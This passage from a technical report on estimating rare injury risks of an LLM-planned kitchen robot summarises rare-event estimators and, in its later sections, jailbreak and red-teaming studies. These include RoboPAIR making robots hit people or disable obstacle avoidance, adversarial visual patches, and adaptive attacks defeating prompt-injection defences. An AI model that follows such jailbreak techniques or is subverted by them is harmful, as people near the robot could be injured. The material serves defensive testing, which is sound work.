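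Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an object the robot can't hold safely, the planner tries to lift it anyway in 38.6% of those cases, and 1% of those attempts injure someone. Then p is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly four times the target. To meet the target, the planner would have to make this mistake less than 10% of the time. A 164-item test can establish that with 95% confidence if the planner makes no more than nine mistakes and the items resemble the hazards it will meet in use. A tenfold error in either of the other two figures, which are assumed, would cause a tenfold error in p, so the developer would still need logs from real kitchens to replace the 1 in 1,000 and physical simulation or injury data to replace the 1%.

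## Estimating rare outputs of the language model itself

A dangerous plan from the kitchen robot's planner is text before it is movement, so a developer can look for such plans without simulating the kitchen. Researchers have built several estimators for rare language-model outputs, and they measure two different quantities:

- The random-input probability is the chance that an input drawn from some distribution leads to a bad output. It can be above zero even if the model always picks its most likely token and so always gives the same answer to the same input.
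- The fixed-input probability, r(x), is the chance that one particular input x leads to a bad output because the model draws its tokens at random.

If a planner draws tokens at random, its overall rate is the average of r(x) over all requests. If one request in 1,000 has r = 10⁻³ and the others have r = 0, the overall rate is 10⁻⁶. A developer who tries 500 requests once each has a 61% chance of never trying a risky one, and even a risky request produces a safe plan 99.9% of the time.

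### Random inputs

The simplest random-input problem is to estimate the share of inputs for which the model ranks a given token first. For the kitchen robot, the token might be "yes" in answer to "Is this pan cool enough to hand over?"

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares three kinds of estimator on this problem. The models are transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any robot's planner. The inputs come from eight distributions, and the target tokens have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in that sample, so its reference value has a relative error of about 50%.

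The first kind of estimator is importance sampling over inputs. A program changes the words of an input to make the target token more likely, then weights each input by its probability under the original distribution. For the rarest tokens, this method often found no input that triggered the token and returned zero.

The second kind extrapolates from activations, the internal numbers the model computes. It rescales the activations from n ordinary inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and pairs every first part with every remainder, so ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the target token ranks first.

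This treats the two parts as independent, although the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, when the first part strongly favours "yes", the remainder might always favour "no" even more. Pairing that first part with the remainder from another input then creates an activation that no real input produces. In the tests, this method never returned zero, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

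The third method applies adaptive splitting to activations instead of inputs. The program fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the rescaled activations and scores each one by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token. It uses the gradient of the fitted distribution to keep the copies realistic as it moves them at random. These estimates were less biased than the second method's, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tail.

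The ranking of the second and third methods depends on how the loss function penalises errors. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the third method, splitting, did better in most comparisons. The second method did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises an estimate ten times too low 4.8 times as heavily as one ten times too high. Underestimates are also worse for a robot developer. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound, because it can still underestimate the probability of the one output that matters.

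Two other studies apply subset simulation to larger models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes random changes to prompts and keeps those that produce increasingly severe responses. The procedure yields a probability, as well as example prompts and responses at each level of severity, which engineers can read.

SCARCE, the learned-score method by Wang and colleagues, estimates how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) occur across a fleet when a fraction η of the traffic is adversarial. It computes the score from the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. For η of 10⁻³ or more, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about ±28%, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to within a few per cent.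 The method also produces an upper limit that remains valid if the tester stops the run early.

### Forecasting from a small sample of requests

A developer may have 1,000 logged requests and want to know how the planner will handle a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the riskiest request in a large set from the riskiest ones in a small set. The method has four steps:

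1. Measure r(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for every request in the sample.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −log(−log r).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the larger set, such as one in a million.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the tail of the scores approaches a straight line.

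Suppose the riskiest 1% of the 1,000 requests have r of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest one has r = 10⁻³. Along a line through those two points, −log r shrinks by a quarter for every tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the forecast for the riskiest request in a million is r = 5.4%. The line also implies that the riskiest 1% of requests contribute about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate of bad plans. More than half of that comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000, which a sample of 1,000 barely covers.

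Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions. In most tests, r was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. The team then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

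The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

A harder test counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, which required sampling 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but 500 answers are too few to distinguish an r of 10⁻⁴ from zero. Importance sampling could measure smaller values of r, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

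The forecasts extend over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. A fitted line can't account for a kind of request absent from the log, such as the first request to cook with a toddler on the counter. It also doesn't cover attackers who change their requests in response to the robot.

### One input, many possible answers

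Safety training makes harmful answers rare but seldom impossible. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer, first when the model gave one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

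| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate r(x) with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal. They make this version by activation steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes. The vector is the average activation over a set of harmful examples minus the average over harmless ones. They weight each harmful answer by the product, over its tokens, of the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

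Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never write those answers. To keep the steered model close to the original, the program can blend the two models' probabilities at each token. It can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, since the opening words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. The team uses the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point from trial runs on 10% of the requests.

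With 1,000 steered answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. Across its tests, the team reports that steered sampling was 10 to 20 times as efficient as plain sampling. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. The smallest non-zero estimate the team lists is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which plain sampling can't check. Such an estimate could be far too low if the steered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original model gives.

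A precise r(x) also applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the average would be at least 0.007, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original. In plain sampling, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A kitchen-robot developer would therefore learn more from rough estimates for many wordings of "pass me the pan" than from a precise estimate for one.

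Another method uses an unsafe version of the model without importance weights. It blends that version's logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities, with the original model's and measures how often the blend gives harmful answers. If 10% of answers are harmful when the original model makes up 60% of the blend, and 1% are harmful at 80%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.1% for the original model alone. On Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling to separate requests that led to a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries from requests that never did. That test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are.

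The straight line is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold. Like learning from weaker versions of a robot, using it relies on the two models failing in similar ways. If they fail differently, the line predicts the rate of the wrong failure.

### Steering the text as it grows

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo works on many unfinished texts at once. After each token, a "twist" function estimates how likely each text is to end in the target event. The program copies promising texts and drops unpromising ones, tracking weights so that the final estimate applies to the original model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) explains that the twist is needed because an unfinished text gives no direct signal when only the finished text determines whether the event has happened. An August 2026 variant adds adaptive levels, as splitting does.

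Estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo can still vary widely between runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests the method on a prompt about two friends, for which direct sampling puts the event's probability at 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. The method's estimates averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, which is 70% too high. Their spread was more than three times their average, and 7.5% of them were zero.

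Weighted ensemble sampling, the alternative in the same study, groups unfinished texts by a measure of progress towards the event. It copies texts in groups that have few, dividing each text's weight among its copies, and merges texts in groups that have many, adding their weights, so the total weight stays the same. With a measure based on the model's fourth layer, the average estimate was 12% too low, with a spread of 1.26 × 10⁻⁵. Changing one other setting made the spread eleven times larger, and a measure based on the third layer gave an average estimate that was 45% too low. A developer who doesn't know the true probability would have trouble choosing between settings.

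If the event has a graded score, the tester can estimate the score's whole distribution. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) for the readability of stories by TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model. They sampled from versions of the model's output distribution tilted towards different readability scores, then reweighted the stories. The main experiment used 6.68 million stories, which is a lot even for such a small model.

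When the event is a particular piece of text, an exact calculation can replace much of the sampling. Planners often control a robot by writing function calls, so a developer might want to know how often the planner writes one that switches off collision checking. Plain sampling counts the times that call appears. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* adds up the probability that the call comes next at every position in each sampled text. A position where that probability is 10⁻⁶ adds 10⁻⁶ to the sum, even though the call almost never appears there.

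The estimate stays unbiased but requires a few extra token evaluations per position. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 with 7,647 sequences of one to six words. With 4,000 sampled texts, the method estimated the frequency of 79.7% of the sequences to within 20% relative error, compared with 11.4% for plain sampling. For sequences of seven or more tokens, even 4 million plain samples contained no examples, so the method's estimates for those sequences have no independent check. The method is better suited to estimating the probability of a forbidden function call than that of a dangerous plan, because a planner can write such a plan in countless ways.

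### Weights over long plans

Importance weights multiply over tokens, so they degenerate over long texts as they do over long rollouts. If the proposal averages the steered and original models' probabilities equally at every token, it gives each token at least half its original probability, so each token multiplies the weight by at most 2. Over 100 tokens, the limit on the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too high to be useful in practice. If the program steers only the first ten tokens and then switches to the original model, the limit falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

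A defensive mixture, like the one Dietrich and colleagues used, is safer. For each plan, the program flips a coin to decide whether the steered model or the original writes the whole text. No importance weight can then exceed 2, however long the plan is. But dangerous plans that the steered model rarely writes still appear almost only in the half of the sample written by the original model.

Longer outputs still require more samples. Suppose the steered model's divergence from the ideal proposal is 0.05 per token. By the formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis, a 100-token plan needs about e⁵, or 150, samples. A planner that reasons for 1,000 tokens before acting needs about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and conversations, but tested it only on single answers without a reasoning stage. For a planner that writes a new instruction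 every few seconds, a tester could steer only the call that decides what to pick up.

Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who rents a planner from another company can't use steering unless that company runs the test.

### From a bad plan to an injury

A bad plan doesn't always hurt anyone. The arm may fail to grasp the pan, the person may step back, or the planner may notice the mistake at its next check. The probability of injury through a bad plan is the average, over scenes and requests, of

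P(bad plan | scene, request) × P(injury | bad plan, scene, request).

The tester has to multiply the two probabilities within each scene before averaging. Suppose a child is nearby in 1% of tasks. The child's questions raise the planner's probability of writing a bad plan to 10⁻³, and a bad plan injures someone 10% of the time. In all other tasks, the probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 0.1%. The injury probability is then about 10⁻⁶ per task. A tester who averages each probability over all tasks and then multiplies gets 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 46 times too low, because bad plans and vulnerable people occur together.

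One way to preserve that link is to carry each plan through to the physical simulation:

1. Draw a scene and a request from P0.
2. Let the steered planner write the plan, and record its importance weight.
3. Run the plan in the simulator with ordinary physics and ordinary human movement.
4. Add the weight to the total if someone is injured, and divide the total by the number of rollouts at the end.

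Only the tokens contribute to the weight, because the program leaves the distributions of scenes, requests and physics unchanged. Angell and colleagues' extension to conversations has the same structure, with a simulated user in place of the kitchen. If the planner acts several times, the program multiplies the weights of all the steered calls.

This procedure counts injuries directly, so it doesn't need a judge to decide which plans look dangerous. A judge reading only the text could miss the danger in "put the bowl in the microwave", which is harmful only if the bowl is metal. The steered planner still has to write dangerous plans more often than the original does. A steering vector built from harmful answers to malicious questions may not achieve this, so the developer would probably need examples of plans that caused physical harm.

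Suppose the planner writes a bad plan in one task in 10,000, and 1% of bad plans injure someone, so p = 10⁻⁶. If the steered planner writes bad plans half the time and all of them have equal weights, 10% precision takes about 20,000 rollouts. At $0.95 each, they would cost $19,000, compared with $95 million for plain sampling. This 5,000-fold saving is far larger than the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues measured on text. With a 20-fold saving, the test would take 5 million rollouts and cost $4.75 million.

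The tester can reduce computation further by saving each bad plan and running it many times with different human movements and sensor noise. If the planner makes no further decisions during these runs, they need no language model calls. They measure the chance that the saved plan hurts someone, but 100 runs of one plan can't replace testing 100 different plans.

Injuries that follow a good plan need a separate estimate. For example, the planner may correctly instruct the robot to set a pan down, but the VLA may swing the pan into someone's arm. If such accidents have a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per task, only 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the kitchen robot's target remains for injuries caused by the planner's mistakes.

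## Attackers who adapt to the robot

All the estimates so far assume a fixed operating distribution P0, in which people's requests and movements don't depend on the robot's weaknesses. An adaptive adversary, such as someone who wants the kitchen robot to burn a person, can watch how the robot responds, drop the attempts that fail and build on the ones that nearly work. The scenes the robot meets then depend on its weaknesses.

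A printed picture might make a robot's arm swing to the left. That exact picture has almost no chance of appearing in a kitchen under P0, so it adds almost nothing to p. But once an attacker finds it and sticks it on a fridge, the robot may see it during every task. A robot can therefore meet the target of 10⁻⁶ injuries per task and still be easy to use as a weapon. A log of past attacks doesn't give the distribution of future attacks, because attackers change their methods when a software update stops the old ones from working.

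### Frequency, budget and the worst case

A developer who still wants a number can split the risk into three factors:

injuries per year = λ × S(k) × h.

Here λ is the number of attacks on the fleet per year, S(k) is the chance that an attack succeeds within k attempts, and h is the average number of injuries per successful attack. The attack budget includes the number of attempts, the attacker's computing power, and the attacker's access to the system.

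The value of k has to match how persistent attackers are. Suppose 100 people a year attack the fleet. Ninety give up after ten attempts, and ten carry on for 1,000. If S(10) is 2% and S(1,000) is 60%, about eight succeed, including six of the persistent ten. A test that stopped after ten attempts would predict two successes.

The frequency λ is harder to estimate. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 58 records of attacks and caution that the number of papers on a type of attack measures how much researchers study it, not how often it happens. λ also depends on S(k), because attackers copy attacks that work.

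Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, leave frequency out and ask how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. If r(a) is the chance that one particular attack a succeeds, the worst case is

V = max r(a), taken over every attack within the budget.

Nobody can try every picture and every sentence, so a search gives only a lower bound on V. If it finds an attack that works 40% of the time, V is at least 40%. If it finds nothing, V could still be anything up to 100%.

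Even the lower bound can come out too high. Suppose a search tries 1,000 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. More likely than not, at least one will succeed seven or more times out of ten. The tester therefore has to run the best-scoring attack again on fresh rollouts and report its success rate from those.

### Ten thousand tries

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p₁, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

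S(k) = 1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p₁ = 10⁻⁴, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. At $0.95 per simulated rollout, 10,000 attempts on the kitchen robot would cost $9,500.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested chatbots of the time by repeating 159 harmful requests with random variations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 varied attempts at each, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9. The voice version of GPT-4o complied with 71% of spoken requests within 7,200 attempts, which matters for a robot that takes orders by voice.

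These figures don't fit a single p₁. If every request had a 0.6% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on 45% of requests, close to the measured 41%, but 1,000 attempts would already succeed on 99.8%. Some requests are evidently much harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the formula holds for each request separately. The average over requests behaves differently because a few very resistant requests hold it down. Hughes and colleagues had found that this average roughly follows a power law,

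−log S(k) = a k⁻ᵇ,

and Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law requires the density of single-attempt success rates near zero to be proportional to p₁ᵇ⁻¹.

An average success rate can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 1% of a kitchen robot's tasks have a weakness that each attempt has a 0.01 probability of exploiting, and the rest have none. The average success rate is 10⁻⁴. If every task had that rate, 10,000 attempts on one task would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Here, 10,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only about a 1% chance, because the task is probably not a weak one. But an attacker who knows which tasks are weak can reach a 63% chance with only 100 attempts.

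### One working attack, many robots

The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, but an attacker can reuse something that works. Hughes and colleagues report that a prompt that had worked once worked again about 20% of the time.

If someone makes one independent attempt on each of 10,000 robots with identical software, an attack that works with probability 10⁻⁴ per attempt will succeed once on average. If the attacker instead makes all 10,000 attempts on a single robot, they have a 63% chance of finding a prompt that works. That prompt would then succeed about 2,000 times if used once on every robot in the fleet.

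An average injury rate doesn't show this danger. The target of 10⁻⁶ already allows the fleet 73 injuries a year. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that injures 2,000 people adds only 20 to the expected number, so the fleet could meet its target and still be at risk of a disaster. But because the robots run identical software, the developer can also protect all of them with a single update.

Attackers can also prepare on a copy. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) searched for jailbreak prompts by testing them against a language model on a computer, then read the prompts aloud to a commercial robot dog. The robot's maker would have seen none of the failed attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot with long-term memory may store malicious content and act on it in many later tasks, which is another source of dependence between failures.

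### Attacks on robots

Published attack success rates depend on how much the attacker knows about the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights, which in practice suggests an insider or a leak. A grey-box attacker knows some of the design, such as which language model does the planning. A black-box attacker can only talk to the robot and watch what it does. Huang and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most common and grey-box attacks a realistic and dangerous middle ground.

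RoboPAIR, a method Robey and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates the search for prompts that make a robot do something harmful. It adapts PAIR, an earlier attack on chatbots, and revises each prompt up to ten times in response to the target's answers. Robey and colleagues tested each robot five times on each of seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each robot succeeded.

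| Target | Access | Direct request | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving language model | White-box | 5 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Grey-box | 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 3 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

These systems look fairly safe when tested with direct requests, but a fixed template that doesn't adapt succeeded at least 86% of the time. The language models are now old, so the rates describe the robots of 2024. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, whereas an attempt on the Go2 counted only if the robot physically carried out the action.

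Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance. This matters for any estimate that multiplies separate probabilities. If a developer had measured how often a bad plan injures someone in ordinary use, obstacle avoidance would have been on, so the figure would be too low for a robot under attack.

Other attacks target the VLA through its cameras. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested an 18 cm square printed patch in view of a real arm. Their attacker has grey-box access, sees only the start of a task and can't change the patch afterwards. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used simulation to design a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius, relying only on the outputs of two VLAs. They then placed a 3D-printed copy near a real two-armed robot.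 The table gives the robots' task success rates.

| Study | Task | VLA | Without the object | With the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Put a bottle into a pot | OpenVLA | 72% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Move a toy tiger between bowls | OpenVLA | 58% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Average of five tasks | RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Average of five tasks | π0 | 60.2% | 28.4% |

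Each percentage for the patch comes from 50 trials. The 95% interval for the 12% is about 5% to 24%, so chance can't explain the drop from 72%. The same ball design worked on both VLAs, so attacks can carry over between models. It also worked on 13 tasks in simulation.

Neither real-robot comparison includes a harmless object of the same size, which might also distract the robot. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran that control in simulation in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch and 86.0% with a patch made by a black-box attacker. The study counts every failed task as a successful attack, so its "attack success rate" is 23.5% even without an attack.

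None of the patch studies measures injuries. In a demonstration on a real arm, Han and colleagues' patch made the robot stop moving until they removed the patch. Stopping ruins the task but may hurt nobody, unless the robot stops in a dangerous position, such as holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

### What fixed tests miss

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences for language models, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

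The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was widest on a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. A larger fixed test would only have measured the 2% more precisely.

Automated search also missed attacks that people found. On a selected subset of scenarios, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence doesn't prove that it is robust.

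Robot researchers have begun to run adaptive tests, with less one-sided results. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports that a defended VLA facing patches optimised specifically against it completed 81.2% of tasks in one simulated set and 46.6% in a set of longer tasks, compared with 61.4% and 28.6% for a baseline defence. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence that checks whether the camera's view of the robot agrees with the position measured by the robot's internal sensors. Patches designed to leave the robot's appearance undisturbed were little more effective than random noise. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector also struggled to evade it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of, and the 12 defences that Nasr and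 colleagues tested had also looked strong at first.

### Which methods still work

Falsification also works well for attackers who adapt, because they run much the same kind of search. A developer can run it first and fix what it finds. The search space has to match the attacker's options, such as speech, objects left in view and messages the robot reads. The search budget should be at least as large as a determined attacker's.

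Adaptive stress testing needs a different reward when the robot faces an attacker. Its usual reward penalizes disturbances that are improbable under P0, which steers the search away from a planted picture, although the attacker doesn't care how rare the picture is in ordinary kitchens. The tester can replace this penalty with one based on the attempts, money or risk of being caught that an attack involves, so that the search looks for the attack with the lowest penalty instead of the most likely accident.

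Importance sampling can't fix an estimate that leaves out attacks. It gives a picture with almost no density under P0 a weight near zero, no matter how often that picture makes the robot hit someone. The estimate of p is still correct, because p doesn't include failures caused by such attacks.

Once the tester fixes an attack, such as one particular picture on the fridge, the people, lighting and sensor noise are still random. r(a) is therefore an ordinary probability that the tester can estimate by plain sampling, splitting or importance sampling.

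### Success curves by budget

A developer can report S(k), the chance that an attack succeeds within k attempts, as a curve instead of a single probability. The tester chooses an attack program, runs it many times from scratch and records how many attempts each run takes to succeed. Because the program makes its own random choices, S(k) is well defined for that program and can be estimated with ordinary statistics. If 50 independent runs of 1,000 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program's chance of success within 1,000 attempts is less than 5.8%. On the kitchen robot, this test would cost $47,500.

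Developers can also use such a curve to design safeguards. If S(k) rises steeply between 100 and 10,000 attempts, they can make the robot lock itself after 50 refused requests, although this doesn't stop someone who practises on a copy. Liu and colleagues recommend that attack studies report the number of queries, the attacker's access and the physical effort involved, which would make curves from different studies easier to compare.

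The main weakness is that each curve describes only one attack method. Han and colleagues gave two black-box methods the same budgets. As the budget rose from 12,800 to 204,800 queries, their own method's success rate rose from 49% to 100%, while the older method's stayed between 40% and 48%. A tester with only the older method would have concluded that a larger budget makes little difference. The 100% may also come from an easier set of tasks, since the average over all four sets at the largest budget was 86%.

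Extending a curve beyond the tested budget adds further uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts to predict text attack success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as attempts increase. Biroli's five-parameter model, fitted to 100 variations per request, predicted success at 10,000 for small open models. It assumes that each variation is independent of earlier results, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from failure. The tail forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limitation.

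Errors in judging success accumulate with repetition too. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of safe rollouts, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model evaluated the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

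### Bounds over a set of distributions

Another option is to replace P0 with a set of distributions and bound the failure probability for the worst member of the set, an approach called distributional robustness. Suppose attackers reach a share η of tasks and can do anything within their budget there. The failure probability is then at most

(1 − η)p + ηV.

This bound doesn't require a model of how attackers choose, but it does require an upper limit on V, and a search gives only a lower limit. Without further evidence, the developer has to assume V = 1. If the kitchen robot's ordinary failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, attackers can then reach at most one task in two million before the bound exceeds the target. For the fleet of 10,000 robots, that is one task every ten days, whereas a single picture left on one fridge could affect twenty tasks a day.

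A certified defence can lower the limit on V for some attacks. *CertVLA* (2026) presents one for VLAs. Its guarantees cover a whole rollout against visual attacks confined to a limited part of the image, but they ensure task success only if the rollout also meets a further condition. Spoken attacks and larger visual changes need separate guarantees.

A common alternative is to include every distribution Q within a set KL divergence of P0, written D(Q ‖ P0) ≤ ρ. The worst failure probability q in this set satisfies

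q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, q is about 1.2%, which is 12,000 times p. Yet shifting the mean of one normally distributed quantity by 0.45 standard deviations produces a divergence of 0.1. The bound is so loose because it covers the case where the whole shift goes toward making failures more common.

The same set can also be too narrow. If P0 gives a planted picture zero probability, any distribution that includes the picture has an infinite divergence from P0, so the set excludes every such distribution, whatever the value of ρ. KL sets are better suited to gradual changes, such as customers starting to phrase requests differently, than to deliberate attacks. The version with a share η includes new objects, but someone has to justify the value of η, which is as hard to measure as λ.

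### Game models

In a game model, the attacker and the developer are players who respond to each other. Suppose the kitchen robot has time to check each task for either malicious speech or suspicious pictures, but not both. Each check stops all attacks of its type. Unchecked speech attacks succeed 90% of the time and unchecked picture attacks 60%.

If the robot always checks speech, attackers use pictures and succeed 60% of the time. Unchecked speech attacks succeed 90% of the time. If the robot instead randomly checks speech on 60% of tasks and pictures on the other 40%, a speech attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% and a picture attack with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Attackers then gain nothing by switching, and no other mix gives a lower worst-case success rate.

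Unlike fixed tests, this kind of analysis accounts for attackers switching to another route when one is blocked. It can also guide spending on defences without an estimate of λ. But it requires a complete list of attacks and their success rates, and a new attack absent from the list invalidates the 36%. If the attacker can tell which check is running before choosing an attack, the success rate returns to at least 60%.

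Keeping a defence secret may offer little protection against attackers who adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that relies partly on attackers not knowing one of its prompts. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

When nobody can list the attacks in advance, researchers can let programs discover them by playing against each other. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attackers and defenders that rewrite their own code between matches, in simulations of a self-driving car and a humanoid robot. In later rounds, some attackers exploited the new defences. One triggered a rule that made the defender stand down, and the match ended in a collision. The study ran each attacker once against the car's defender and three times against the humanoid's. These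 runs are enough to expose a flaw like this, but far too few to estimate how often it would cause a crash.

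## How errors in the simulator limit the estimate

All the estimates so far describe a simulated robot. The simulation gap is the difference between an agent's behaviour, or its failure probability, in the simulator and in the real world. Better sampling does not close this gap, because every sampling method relies on the simulator's output being correct.

### Four sources of error

Suppose the kitchen robot's developer estimates five injuries per 10 million tasks, half the permitted rate. The table shows how this estimate changes as mistakes are corrected one at a time, ending with the rate in real homes. The numbers are invented.

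| Rate | Injuries per 10 million tasks | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimate, p̂ | 5 | |
| p₁: unlimited rollouts in the same simulator | 5.3 | Sampling error: 0.3 |
| p₂: the failure test also counts burns from steam | 8 | Wrong failure test: 2.7 |
| p₃: wet handles slip as they do in reality | 20 | Wrong physics or sensors: 12 |
| p_real: toddlers are as common as in real homes | 30 | Wrong operating distribution: 10 |

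The total error is the sum of the four steps:

p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + (p₃ − p_real).

More rollouts shrink only the first bracket, which includes any failure modes that the sampling missed inside the simulator. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the developer would arrive at an estimate of 5.3 and still approve a robot that injures people at three times the permitted rate. In this example, all four errors shift the estimate in the same direction. Errors can also cancel, but then the estimate is right only by luck, and the next software update may make it wrong.

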